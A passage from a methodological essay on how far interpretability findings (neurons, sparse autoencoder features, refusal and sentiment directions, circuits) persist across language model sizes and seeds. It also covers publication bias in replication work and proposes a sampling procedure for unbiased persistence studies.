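Other null results appear only on forums. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* describes an attempt to repeat an experiment by the Anthropic researcher Jack Lindsey. The experimenter adds the activity pattern for a concept to a model's internal activity and asks the model whether it notices anything. No case met Lindsey's strict definition of introspection at any of the pattern strengths and layers tried.

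The post also cites a 2026 study by Lederman and Mahowald, in which large open models could detect that something was unusual but couldn't identify the concept. Under a looser criterion, this null result might therefore have counted as a partial success. The experiment tested an ability rather than a circuit, but null transfers of circuits could easily appear in the same kind of venue.

Second Look Research, which runs a summer fellowship for replicating AI safety studies, wants to do this kind of work more systematically. In *Rerunning AI safety papers on every frontier release*, it reports that many of its most interesting results came from repeating earlier experiments on newer or more capable models. It plans a pilot in which a part-time undergraduate reruns a set of experiments whenever a new model comes out, for up to about $5,000 per paper.

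If a rerun finds nothing surprising, the group will post a short note saying so. This policy matters more for estimating persistence than the number of reruns does. If the group posts every result, successes and failures are equally likely to appear, so k is 1 and the observed share needs no correction for unreported tests.

The plan is a limited source of persistence rates. Most of the candidate experiments test behaviour, such as whether models act on hints in a prompt without mentioning them in their reasoning. An exception is a study of whether a model can control its own internal activity when told to think, or not to think, about a concept. One of the group's fellowship projects, *Internal state control is a general property of LLMs*, repeated this study in the Qwen3 family and reports that the finding carries over. Second Look Research also plans to focus on papers it has already replicated,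 because the code is ready. This suits a small budget but may favour findings that have already held up once.

### Why replicators seldom publish

People who do replications give fairly consistent reasons for not publishing them. Second Look Research says the work isn't rewarded, rarely leads to a full paper, and doesn't interest the most talented researchers. The group also found that writing up the results could take longer than the engineering. In addition, a paper's code may be incomplete or use different settings from those in the paper.

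*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar account. Researchers have deadlines for new papers, and checking a small part of someone else's paper brings little prestige or career benefit. Useful results therefore end up in chat servers, social media threads and private messages, where outsiders can't find them and they may eventually disappear.

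Lan and colleagues propose continuous reviewing, a public platform where people could post replications, negative results and partial results at any time, and others could comment on them or carry them further. As an incentive, contributors would build up a visible record of their reviews and experiments. The platform would need users, and Lan and colleagues hadn't yet recruited any. If it worked, it would raise b and make unreported tests easier to count.

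Criticising colleagues can also be awkward. Zephaniah Roe, who later helped supervise the Second Look fellowship, wrote in *zroe1's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong that a well-received safety paper had turned out to be mostly false, and that its good-looking statistics depended on a very specific way of evaluating the results. Roe declined to name the paper when asked, partly because the criticism might be wrong. Roe thought a junior researcher could check how solid a paper is in 10 to 25 hours, so the amount of work wasn't the main obstacle. Because nobody else knows which paper it was, others can't check the claim or include it in a count.

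Publication bias can also favor failures, because a surprising failure can make a good paper. Yin and Steinhardt's finding that induction heads matter less in larger models is interesting because earlier work had led people to expect otherwise. The attempt to reproduce Claude's rhyme planning in small open models became a paper even though its main result was null. Yet another confirmation that a larger model has name movers would be hard to publish. Lan and colleagues include extensions that aren't novel among the results that don't fit into papers, so many successes probably go unreported too.

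The value of k therefore probably varies across mechanisms. For IOI or induction heads, it could be close to 1 or even lower, because people already expect these mechanisms to recur and a failure would be newsworthy. It is probably higher for a mechanism that only one paper has described, because few people would care that the mechanism is missing from another model, while a success would at least make the original finding look more general. This argument doesn't rest on measurements of k, but it's a reason not to apply one correction to the whole literature.

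### Why the standard corrections work badly here

Researchers in medicine and psychology use statistical methods to detect publication bias from the published studies alone. The simplest is the funnel plot, a graph with each study's estimated effect on one axis and its precision on the other. Large, precise studies should cluster near the true effect, and small ones should scatter evenly around it, which gives the plot the shape of a funnel. If the small studies with weak effects are missing, the funnel is lopsided.

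A method called PET-PEESE turns this idea into a correction. The first part, the precision-effect test (PET), fits a line through the published results:

estimated effect = β₀ + β₁ × (standard error)

The standard error measures how imprecise a study is. If only the luckiest small studies get published, published effects will tend to rise with the standard error. PET fits a line to this relationship and uses the intercept, β₀, as the corrected estimate, because it is the predicted effect for a perfectly precise study. PEESE uses the square of the standard error instead, which tends to work better when there is a real effect. Analysts usually start with PET and switch to PEESE if PET's intercept is clearly above zero.

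A selection model includes an explicit assumption about which results get published, such as that journals print every statistically significant result but only an unknown fraction of the others. Fitting the model to the distribution of published results gives estimates of both this fraction and the true effect. If many published results fall just above the threshold for significance and few fall just below it, the fraction is probably small.

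These methods need a fair number of independent studies with graded effects. Research on persistence has few studies, and their main result is often a single yes or no, which has no standard error. A study of several mechanisms can report the share that persist, with a standard error, but that standard error depends on the share even without any bias. If two studies each test ten mechanisms, and nine persist in one and five in the other, the standard errors are about 0.09 and 0.16. The study with the higher share looks more precise even though both are the same size, and this alone can make a funnel plot lopsided.

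Graded outcomes, such as faithfulness or the effect of an ablation, avoid that problem, but their standard errors can be misleadingly small. A researcher who runs 100,000 prompts through one model gets a precise estimate for that model but learns little about whether the mechanism would appear in others.

Precision may also be related to model size, because experiments on large models cost more and researchers tend to run fewer of them or use fewer prompts. If mechanisms persist less often in large models, the less precise studies will have lower persistence rates. Publication bias has the opposite effect, so the two could cancel out and leave a symmetrical funnel. If larger models instead had stronger effects, the funnel could be lopsided even without publication bias.

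Many studies also use the same models, above all GPT-2 small and the Pythia suite. Anything odd about Pythia's training will affect all of them. A standard formula gives the effective number of independent tests:

effective number = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of tests, m is the number of tests on each pair of models, and ρ is the correlation between results from the same pair. With a correlation of 0.5, 20 tests spread evenly over four pairs carry about as much information as seven independent tests, far too few to fit a line or a selection model reliably.

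Yes-or-no outcomes are an especially serious problem for selection models, because the published results contain only one relevant number, the share of successes, from which to estimate two unknowns, π and k. An observed share of 90% fits every persistence rate in its row of the earlier table exactly. More published tests of the same kind would make the 90% more precise but wouldn't help to choose between those rates.

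### Reporting a range

The published results can't determine k, so a corrected persistence rate such as 69% mostly reflects the assumed value of k. It's better to report a range of rates and the values of k it covers. If 18 of 20 reported tests succeed, the persistence rate is 95% when k is 0.5 and 47% when k is 10.

That range leaves out sampling error. With only 20 tests, a 95% confidence interval for the share of successes runs from about 68% to 99%, even if all the tests are independent. Combining this interval with the same values of k gives a persistence rate between 18% and 99%. If there are good reasons to think that k lies between 1 and 4, the range narrows only to between 35% and 99%.

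It can be more useful to ask how strong the bias would have to be to overturn a particular conclusion, much as Rosenthal calculated how many hidden null results would be needed to cancel out a published effect. For transfer tests, the answer is

tipping ratio = (observed odds of success) / (odds at the claimed rate)

The 18 successes and two failures give observed odds of 9 to 1. The claim that most mechanisms persist requires a rate above 50%, or odds above 1 to 1, so its tipping ratio is 9. Overturning this claim would take a bias nearly as strong as the one McGreivy and Hakim found in abstracts. The claim that at least 80% persist requires odds of at least 4 to 1, so its tipping ratio is only 2.25, and the milder bias that Franco and colleagues found would be enough to overturn it. Both ratios ignore sampling error, so with 20 tests they overstate how robust the claims are.

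Knowing how many tests researchers ran would help much more than a better formula. Suppose a survey of research groups found that they had run 40 transfer tests and reported 20, of which 18 succeeded. If all the unreported tests failed, the overall success rate would be 18/40, or 45%. If all the unreported tests succeeded, it would be 38/40, or 95%. Calculating this range requires no assumption about k, and the range narrows each time someone finds the result of an unreported test.

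A survey like this would depend on people remembering tests they had dropped. Following a known group of projects from the start, as Franco and colleagues did, would be more reliable. Fellowships that assign replications are a natural place to begin because the organisers know which projects started. Someone could compare that list with what the fellows eventually posted and estimate a and b separately. Even 30 or 40 projects would give a rough first estimate of k in AI safety research, although the result might not hold for researchers whose funders don't expect a write-up.

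## Persistence rates from studies that did not hand-pick mechanisms

A few studies avoid part of the problem of unreported failures by testing everything in a defined set and publishing every outcome. Some are censuses, which test every unit of one kind, such as all the neurons in a model, so the researchers don't choose which mechanisms to test. Others are grids, which limit the choice of model pairs by testing a few mechanisms in every pairing of a list of models. Researchers still choose the criterion for success in both kinds of study, and most censuses so far don't compare models of different sizes.

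### Neurons in models that differ only in seed

Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, took five models with the design of GPT-2 medium, each trained from a different seed, and recorded every neuron's activity on 100 million tokens. For each neuron in one model, they found the most strongly correlated neuron in each of the other four. With so many neurons to choose from, some will correlate by chance, so they repeated the search with random mixtures of neurons and subtracted the result:

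excess correlation = (average best correlation with a neuron) − (average best correlation with a random mixture)

Only 1,253 of 98,304 neurons (1.3%) had an excess correlation above 0.5. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M, but 4.2% in GPT-2 small. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge that no threshold is principled. They suggest that the share might fall as models grow, but leave the question open. Size can't fully explain the differences, because GPT-2 small and Pythia-160M are about the same size and their rates differ threefold.

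They treated a change of seed as the smallest possible change, so that the persistence rate across seeds would be a rough upper limit on the rate across larger changes. This is plausible for single neurons matched by their activity, but not guaranteed. A larger model might have a dedicated neuron for something that a small model spreads over several, so a neuron could have a closer match in a larger model than in another model of its own size.

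Broader patterns can also persist when few individual neurons do. In all five models, neurons that raise the probability of a group of related tokens become common from about halfway through the layers, and neurons that lower it become more common near the end. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models from 410M to 6.9B parameters, but they didn't look for matching individual neurons across those sizes.

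Later work suggests that the few recurring neurons contribute to model performance. *Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. Over 80% of them still had counterparts at later checkpoints, and ablating them significantly increased the models' loss.

### Features found by sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained on the activity at one point in a language model. It rewrites that activity as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each feature has a meaning people can recognise.

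Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same MLP block of Pythia-160M, with the same text in the same order, changing only the seed. An autoencoder has one set of weights for detecting features and another for writing them back. A feature counted as shared only if it matched the same feature in the other autoencoder on both sets of weights, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. By this test, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. With nine autoencoders, about 35% of the features in any one appeared in none of the others.

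In Llama 3 8B, two autoencoders shared only 30% of their features. The lower overlap may not be due to model size, because the autoencoders for Llama had four times as many features, and Paulo and Belrose found that autoencoders with more features overlap less even on the same model.

These comparisons use the same language model, so its true persistence rate is 100%. The figures of 42% and 30% therefore measure how repeatable the autoencoder method is. If an autoencoder trained on a small model shared 40% of its features with one trained on a large model, the two language models might differ a great deal or not at all.

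A study could also make the opposite error and mistake a shared starting point for a shared feature. Paulo and Belrose learned from researchers at Google DeepMind that every autoencoder in the widely used Gemma Scope collection started from the same seed. They think an earlier study's success in matching features between layers probably depended on this. Studies that use such a collection to compare model sizes could have the same problem.

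Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and checked how often each feature from one run reappeared in the others. On average, a feature reappeared in about 75% of them. Their test, which compared only decoder weights, was looser than Paulo and Belrose's. About 52% of features reappeared in at least 95% of runs, and 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

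The unstable features were rarer. Removing four times as many of them, to compensate, still hurt the model's predictions much less than removing stable ones. The unstable features also tended to lie in the same region of the activity space in every run, so the autoencoders seem to have divided up that region in different ways.

Gerasimov and colleagues showed how this can happen using artificial data. They generated activity from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly in every run, but features in the plane reappeared only about 25% of the time, even though the underlying features never changed. This shows that a census of features can miss structure that persists, though it doesn't prove that all instability in real models arises this way.

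The share of stable features also depends on the type of autoencoder. With an older type, 81% of features were stable on the same GPT-2 layer, although that type reproduced the model's activity less accurately.

In *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025) learned a linear map between the activations of a small model and a larger one from the same family. They used it to transfer the small model's autoencoder to the larger model instead of training a second one. For GPT-2 small and GPT-2 medium, they scored every feature that was ever active by how well its estimated contribution to the next token correlated between the two models.

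Features that respond to sentence structure, such as the last comma in a list, transferred fairly consistently. Features that respond to meaning tended to transfer either well or badly. Chen and colleagues don't convert these transfer scores into a persistence rate. The scores are correlational, and the labels for the two kinds of feature are noisy.

They found a similar split when they transferred directions that make a model answer in a particular language between Gemma 2 2B and 9B. For some languages the transferred direction worked as well as the target model's own, and for others it hardly worked. It tended to work better for more common languages. An average across languages would hide this split, and a study that tested only common languages would overestimate the persistence rate.

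### Directions carried between 11 models

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability Is Not Model-Specific*, built the largest grid. It has 11 models from five families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which makes 110 ordered pairs. They tested three tools, each a direction in a model's activity:

- **Refusal:** the average activity on harmful requests minus the average on harmless ones. Adding it makes a model refuse harmless requests.
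- **Correctness:** the activity on right answers minus the activity on wrong ones, which they used to pick answers to multiple-choice questions.
- **Sentiment:** the activity on positive film reviews minus the activity on negative ones.

For each pair, they ran both models on the same unlabelled prompts, fitted a linear map from one model's activity to the other's, and carried the direction through it. They then calculated

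recovery = (effect of the carried direction − effect of none) / (effect of the target's own direction − effect of none)

The results depended heavily on which prompts they used to fit the map:

| Prompts used to fit the map | Refusal | Correctness, ARC | Correctness, TruthfulQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grade-school maths only | 2% | −66% | 15% |
| Ordinary questions | 54% | 16% | 77% |
| Ordinary questions and prompts like the tool's own | 102% | 88% | 98% |

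With the best map, the size gap made no difference to how well refusal directions transferred. Llama 3.2 1B's direction recovered 101% of the refusal effect in Llama 3.1 70B, and the reverse transfer recovered 96%. Random directions recovered at most 1%.

A null transfer may therefore occur because the prompts used to make the map did not include the right kind. Armstrong and colleagues score how well the map's prompts cover a tool. For refusal, recovery averaged 99% when coverage was at least 0.95 and 4% when it was below 0.8. They think this explains earlier reports that maps made in one subject area fail in another.

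The 102% is weaker evidence of a shared mechanism than it looks. The errors of a linear regression average to about zero within any group of training prompts that the source model's activity separates from the rest. If the source separates harmful requests from harmless ones, a map fitted on both will send each group's average close to the target's own average for that group, so the carried direction will be close to the target's own direction almost automatically. The result therefore shows that both models separate the two kinds of request and that this separation controls refusal in the target, but not that both models compute it in the same way.

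Recovery measures the size of an effect, not the share of mechanisms that pass a test, so it is also not a persistence rate. Armstrong and colleagues report one figure that is closer to a count. When they added 16 harmful and 16 harmless prompts to the map, recovery was at least 80% in 97% of 500 runs. But these runs repeat one mechanism over 100 pairs of models, so they provide little evidence about how many other mechanisms would pass.

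Some selection remains, because the researchers chose three tools that already worked and dropped a target if its own version of the tool failed. Mistral-7B refused only 9% of harmful requests, so it was not a target for refusal. The two smallest models were not targets for correctness on ARC. Dropping these targets makes sense when measuring recovery, since the formula would otherwise divide by a number close to zero. If a persistence study counted the dropped pairs as failures, the refusal direction could persist in at most 100 of 110 pairs (91%), and the ARC direction in at most 90 (82%).

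Other studies have had less success. Armstrong and colleagues cite work by Syed in which a direction for misaligned behaviour was mapped across four model families and changed behaviour about as much as random directions did.

### Circuits predicted from a smaller model

Shao and colleagues tested their learned mapping between circuits on six tasks and several pairs of models. They scored each predicted circuit by its average faithfulness over a range of circuit sizes and compared it with a circuit found directly in the target model.

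The published ratios divide one score by the other, although a random mapping scores about 0.25. Subtracting this baseline from both scores changes the results considerably. The last column uses scores for each task from mappings trained without that task, and averages them over all tasks before taking the ratio.

| Models | Multiple choice, as published | Multiple choice, baseline subtracted | All tasks, baseline subtracted |
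|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 3B | 103% | 105% | 150% |
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 50% | 34% | 43% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 45% | 27% | 27% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 28% | 6% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 33% | 14% | 6% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 29% | 6% | 7% |

The size gap explains less of this variation than it seems to. Transfer from 3B to 8B was worse than from 1B to 8B, although the size gap is smaller. Circuits predicted from the 1B model also had almost the same average score in the 3B model (0.44) as in the 8B model (0.46). The ratio fell because direct search scored 0.73 in the 8B model, compared with 0.38 in the 3B model.

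Meta made the 1B and 3B Llama models by pruning the 8B model from Llama 3.1 and training the pruned models further, so their components may be easier to match than those of independently trained models.

The low Qwen scores could mean that the mechanisms differ, that the importance scores are noisy, or that the mapping is too simple. An appendix reports another poor result, for GPT-2 on IOI, the only task in this set that GPT-2 small does well on. The circuit found directly in GPT-2 medium scored 1.42, but the circuits predicted from GPT-2 small scored 0.22 and 0.25, no better than random. A reader collecting null transfers could easily miss this result because the paper's abstract mentions only Llama and Qwen.

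### Finding a circuit in every model

*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) presents CircuitKIT, a software library, and uses it to search for circuits for IOI and greater-than in six models from 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. It reports all 12 results. Patching the circuit's activity from a normal run into a corrupted one restored at least 91% of the behaviour in every case. Keeping the circuit and setting everything else to zero gave scores from 0.24 to 1.00.

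These results don't show whether the models use the same mechanisms. Seth and colleagues didn't compare circuits across models, and the overlaps of 0.80 to 0.92 they report are between repeat searches in a single model. Every model that can do a task must have some circuit for it, even if no two models do it in the same way. The circuits were also large. The one in Llama 3.2 1B contained 371 of 528 components.

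Another of their experiments shows that faithfulness alone doesn't identify a mechanism. They ran six search methods on IOI in GPT-2 small. One method's circuit scored 0.89 on patching and 1.00 on ablation, but its top 15 components included 12 MLP blocks and none of the heads Wang and colleagues identified.

Two other studies report similarities between models without giving a persistence rate. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) found a few attention heads that many tasks depend on, at similar positions in all the Llama models and two Qwen models it tested. *Cognitive Mirrors* (2025) compared maps of what heads do and found similar patterns in two sizes each of Llama, Qwen and Yi.

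### Why the rates differ

| Study | What it counted | Compared | Criterion | Result | Remaining selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gurnee and colleagues | Every neuron | Seeds of one model | Excess correlation above 0.5 | 1.3% to 4.2% | Small models, arbitrary threshold |
| Paulo and Belrose | Every autoencoder feature | Autoencoders on one model | Cosine of 0.7, both sets of weights | 30% to 42% | Type and size of autoencoder |
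| Gerasimov and colleagues | Every autoencoder feature | Autoencoders on one model | Cosine of 0.7, writing weights | 75% | Type and size of autoencoder |
| Chen and colleagues | Every active feature | GPT-2 small and medium | Correlated contributions to the next token | No single rate | One pair, one layer of each |
| Armstrong and colleagues | Refusal direction | 100 pairs, 1B to 72B | Share of the target's own effect | 54% or 102%, depending on the map | Known tools, working targets |
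| Shao and colleagues | Circuits for five or six tasks | Six pairs, 0.5B to 8B | Faithfulness relative to direct search | 6% to 150% | Benchmark tasks, related models |
| Seth and colleagues | Circuits for two tasks | No models compared | None for sameness | No rate | Two familiar tasks |

These rates depend more on the choice of unit and criterion than on the distance between models. About 1% of neurons persist when only the seed changes, while transferring a refusal direction from a 1B model to a 70B model recovers 101% of the effect.

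How much persistence a study finds in GPT-2 depends heavily on the unit it compares. Few GPT-2 neurons have close counterparts, even in another model of the same size. But when Chen and colleagues ran the first half of GPT-2 small, mapped its activity into GPT-2 medium and used that model to finish the computation, the combination predicted text about as well as GPT-2 small does alone (a loss of 3.08 against 3.07). The two models can hold much of the same information while dividing it among their neurons differently.

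Changing the criterion can change the result even when the unit and the models stay the same, as the refusal results show. The choice of target models has a smaller but predictable effect, because dropping models in which a tool fails can only raise the rate.

### Whether less selected studies find less persistence

Tigges and colleagues found familiar types of head carrying out indirect object identification (IOI) in every Pythia size they checked, while the neuron census found counterparts for only 1% to 4% of neurons. This difference can't be attributed to hand-picking, because the first study compared types of head across model sizes and the second compared single neurons across seeds.

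The grid of refusal directions has persistence rates as high as any in the studies of hand-picked mechanisms, but its mechanisms were chosen the same way, so it doesn't settle the matter either. No study here causally tests an unselected set of mechanisms over a wide range of model sizes.

A fairer comparison would use the same models and criterion for familiar and unfamiliar mechanisms. The results of Shao and colleagues allow a rough version of this, because their tasks come from the benchmark by Mueller and colleagues, with its mix of much-studied tasks (IOI and arithmetic) and little-studied ones (simple multiple choice and two sets of ARC questions). Arithmetic has to be left out, because in several models the direct circuits for it score too close to random for a ratio to mean much. The same is true of IOI in the pair from Llama 1B to 3B, which leaves five pairs. Recovery here again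 has the baseline subtracted and uses mappings trained on other tasks:

| Models | IOI | Three little-studied tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, 1B to 8B | 21% | 28% |
| Llama 3, 3B to 8B | 84% | 11% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 1.5B | 2% | 1% |
| Qwen2.5, 0.5B to 3B | 8% | 5% |
| Qwen2.5, 1.5B to 3B | 17% | 4% |

IOI transfers better in four of the five pairs, as expected if researchers tend to study mechanisms that persist. But only one of the four differences is large, and the pairs share models, so they are not independent. IOI also differs from the other tasks in ways other than familiarity, and the multiple-choice test has only 50 prompts. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that hand-picking inflates the persistence rate, and it can't reliably show by how much.

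## Drawing a fair sample of behaviours and models

To measure how much hand-picking inflates the persistence rate, researchers would have to test mechanisms that nobody chose for being easy to explain. The procedure below has five steps: state the target quantity, list the behaviours to draw from, split those with several mechanisms, choose the models, and search from both ends. Published work already provides methods for listing and splitting behaviours, and suitable suites of models. The two-way search and the combination of all five steps are proposals.

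### Step 1: State the target quantity

The first choice is whether to count every mechanism equally or weight each one by how often it is used. A weighted persistence rate is easier to estimate because a few common mechanisms make up much of the total. An unweighted rate depends heavily on rare mechanisms, which are the hardest to list.

The second choice is between forward persistence and backward coverage. A study that can afford both should report both.

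The third choice is whether to stay within one model family. Models from one family usually share their training text and general design, so a difference between them is more likely to come from size. Comparing families better matches what people want to know when they apply a finding from Pythia to a commercial model, but the models then differ in many ways besides size.

Writing the target as a question helps readers see what the result won't cover. For example, the question "Of the mechanisms behind Pythia-160M's confident next-token predictions on ordinary text, what share also operates in Pythia-410M?" excludes long answers, uncertain predictions and other model families.

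### Step 2: Build a sampling frame

A sampling frame is the list from which a study draws its cases. Ideally, every behaviour, whether or not anyone can explain it, has a known chance of entering the sample.

The simplest sampling frame is ordinary text, from which researchers pick tokens at random and study how the model predicts each one. This samples behaviours in proportion to how often the model uses them, and nobody has to decide what counts as a task. But rare behaviours hardly ever appear. A behaviour used in 1 in 100,000 predictions has about a 1% chance of entering a sample of 1,000.

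A single prediction may also depend on several mechanisms. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, measured how well Pythia models of different sizes predict about 10 million tokens. Most of the tokens they inspected got easier to predict at several model sizes, which suggests that several skills contribute to each prediction.

**Clusters of predictions.** Michaud and colleagues also developed a way to group predictions automatically. If a model uses the same internal module for two predictions, then training on either one should change the same weights in similar ways. Their method has four steps:

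1. Collect predictions that the model gets right with high confidence.
2. For each one, calculate the gradient, which records how a small change in each weight would affect the loss.
3. Score each pair of gradients by the angle between them: similarity = 1 − angle/180°.
4. Run a clustering algorithm that groups predictions with similar gradients.

They applied this to 10,000 predictions by Pythia-70M and asked for 400 clusters. Many but not all of the clusters were coherent. Most clusters contained predictions of a single token, usually for a consistent reason. One contained predictions of the next number in a sequence.

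This frame leaves out a lot. It includes only tokens that the model predicted with at least 90% probability. Such tokens are common, but most of the model's total loss comes from much harder ones. Michaud and colleagues also excluded predictions that the model could make by repeating an earlier three-token sequence, because these were so common and clustered badly. A study that copied this filter would miss many uses of induction, the field's best-known mechanism.

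The cluster sizes are only a rough guide to how often the model uses each skill. In the theory behind the method, the frequency of the kth most common skill is proportional to 1/k^s. Michaud and colleagues expected s to be about 1.08 but measured 1.24 from the clusters, with an uncertainty of at least 0.2. The 100 most common skills would account for about 35% of use if s were 1.08 and 71% if it were 1.24.

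Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, used a different signal for clustering. They estimated how each attention head in Pythia-14M would respond if a given prediction became slightly more common in the training data. They obtained 510 clusters from 780,000 predictions and checked 30 of the clusters at random. In most of those 30, a single theme described over 90% of the examples.

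The clusters come from a sample of 60,000 predictions from each of 13 parts of Pythia's training text, regardless of how large each part was. Anyone using them to estimate a rate weighted by use would have to correct for this. The clustering algorithm also rejects groups that aren't well separated from the rest, so some behaviours are left out of the list.

*Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* (2025) groups tokens by how the model's loss on them changes during training. This could find skills that a model learns suddenly, but may miss those it learns gradually.

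Benchmarks include behaviours that are hard to find by clustering single tokens, such as answering science questions, and they come with correct answers. But people chose the tasks, and small models fail many of them. In *PolyPythias*, models of up to 410 million parameters did no better than chance on four of eight benchmarks. Many benchmarks also share a multiple-choice format, so they may all test the same answer-picking mechanism.

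| Frame | Main advantage | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Random predictions | Reflects ordinary use | Rare behaviours, long answers |
| Clusters | Groups predictions without a list of known tasks | Uncertain predictions, behaviours that don't cluster, long answers |
| Benchmark tasks | Includes harder behaviours | Whatever nobody made a benchmark for |

Clusters are probably the best main sampling frame, because they come closest to a list of mechanisms. A study could add a small random sample of predictions to estimate what share of ordinary use falls outside every cluster. It could also include some benchmark tasks and report their persistence rate separately.

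### Step 3: Split behaviours that have several mechanisms

A cluster that looks like one behaviour can contain several mechanisms. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) applied variants of Michaud and colleagues' method to Pythia-70M and automatically extracted thousands of circuits. In one cluster, the model predicted the next item in a sequence using both general succession features and narrow induction features that recognised particular patterns.

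High faithfulness doesn't rule this out. Rai and colleagues mixed addition prompts with entity-binding prompts and searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B:

| Circuit found on | Faithfulness on addition | Faithfulness on entity binding |
|---|---|---|
| Addition only | 0.92 | −0.17 |
| Entity binding only | 0.12 | 0.60 |
| Equal mixture | 0.92 | 0.70 |

The mixed circuit did at least as well on both tasks as the separate circuits, although neither separate circuit worked on the other's task. A researcher who saw only the mixed circuit could easily have mistaken it for a single mechanism.

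Rai and colleagues' method, Data-driven Circuit Discovery (DCD), groups the examples before searching for circuits:

1. Score the importance of every connection separately for each example.
2. For each example, keep the smallest set of connections that accounts for 99% of the total importance.
3. Compress each set to 20 numbers and group the examples whose numbers are similar.
4. Search for a circuit in each group with any existing method.

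DCD separated different tasks well. When given a mixture of IOI and repeated-sequence examples in GPT-2 small, it produced seven groups, each containing only one task.

DCD was less reliable within a task. In seven of the 136 pairs of task variants, neither variant's circuit worked on the other, and DCD mostly put these variants in different groups. In four of those seven pairs, the groups' circuits worked on clearly different variants, whereas the circuits of random groups showed some separation of this kind in two. For the other 129 pairs, DCD wasn't consistently better than random grouping.

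Choosing the number of groups is also difficult. The automatic rule split the within-task mixtures into too many groups, so Rai and colleagues set the number of groups to the number of variants. In a study of automatically discovered behaviours, the number of variants would be unknown.

A persistence study should therefore test each proposed split before accepting it. A reasonable rule is to accept a split only if each group's circuit fails on new examples from the other group and random groups of the same size don't show the same pattern. The study also needs a rule for cases where only one of the two circuits works on both groups, which happened in 86 of the 136 pairs. One option is to count these as one mechanism in the main analysis and two in a second analysis. Researchers should settle all splits in the source model before looking at the target model. Otherwise, they could choose the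 split that makes the mechanism appear to persist.

### Step 4: Choose the models

As Trott argues, it is unclear what a representative sample of language models would even be, and researchers have to work with the models that exist. They can at least choose models that differ in size and little else. Several open suites help with this:

| Suite | Sizes | What it allows | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
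| Pythia | 14M to 12B | A wide range of sizes trained on the same text | Extra seeds only up to 410M |
| PolyPythias | 14M to 410M | Ten seeds at each of five sizes | Small models only |
| DataDecide | 4M to 1B | 25 training datasets at each of 14 sizes | Larger models train on more text |
| OLMo 2 | 1B to 32B | Larger models with open data and checkpoints | Needs a seed baseline |

Tigges and colleagues left the original OLMo out of their study because some checkpoints were missing at the time. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes the release of OLMo 2 with its training data, checkpoints and logs, so researchers can now do similar work on larger models. But models in one family can differ in more than size. *Olmo 3* (2025), for example, lists separate training settings for its 7B and 32B models.

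Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025) trained 1,050 models for *DataDecide*, one for each combination of 25 datasets, 14 sizes and three seeds. Researchers can therefore vary the size or the dataset while keeping the other fixed. If a mechanism appears in one model family but not another, such a suite can help show whether the training data could be the reason. However, for models below 1B parameters, the training runs for the second and third seeds stop after a quarter of the full length.

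Models of different sizes can't all be trained on both the same amount of text and the same amount of text per parameter. The Pythia models each trained on 300 billion tokens, which is roughly 21,000 tokens per parameter for the 14M model and 25 for the 12B. The DataDecide models trained on 100 tokens per parameter, so the larger ones trained on more text.

Saved checkpoints can help test whether differences between models come from training length rather than size. Pythia-160M had seen as many tokens per parameter after 39% of its training as Pythia-410M had at the end. A study could compare the finished 410M model with the 160M model at 39% and at the end of training. If the persistence rate is about the same in both comparisons, training length is a less likely explanation for any differences. The test is imperfect because the learning rate has not yet fallen to its final value at the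 39% checkpoint.

A sample of only final checkpoints may also miss a mechanism that a small model once had and then lost. In *PolyPythias*, accuracy fell partway through training at every size except 410M.

*What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) compares models over the same amount of text, up to their first trillion tokens. It excludes Pythia models below 410M because they performed poorly. Excluding them is sensible for studying when skills appear, but in a persistence study it would remove the models with the most seeds.

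Models of the same size can differ considerably when trained from different random seeds. In *PolyPythias*, agreement between seeds on individual answers to two benchmarks was only about 0.5, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The number of attention heads needed for indirect object identification also varies with the seed, and *Same behavior, different mechanism* reports that in one model it went from two to three and back during the second half of training. A difference of one head between a small and a large model would therefore not be evidence that size has an effect.

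Broader features vary less. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) found the same overall organisation in four seeds of a small model, with some differences in detail. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* describes a similar result from 2023, in which networks trained on group composition, a mathematical task, always learned the same general algorithm but represented it differently depending on the seed. The seed baseline therefore has to use the same criterion of sameness as the comparison across sizes. The effect of size is then

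size effect = (persistence rate between seeds of one size) − (persistence rate between sizes)

The baseline for forward persistence is how often the small model's mechanisms appear in another small model, and the baseline for backward coverage is how often the large model's mechanisms appear in another large model. Researchers using Pythia's released seeds can measure the backward coverage baseline only up to 410M parameters.

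The extra Pythia seeds change the order of the training text as well as the starting weights, while the original models all saw the text in the same order. Researchers who compare original models across sizes but use the extra seeds for the baseline could therefore underestimate the effect of size. Using models with different seeds in both comparisons is safer. Two of the ten 410M runs also had sudden spikes in loss and unusual accuracy, so researchers should decide whether to include them before searching for any mechanisms.

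### Step 5: Search from both ends

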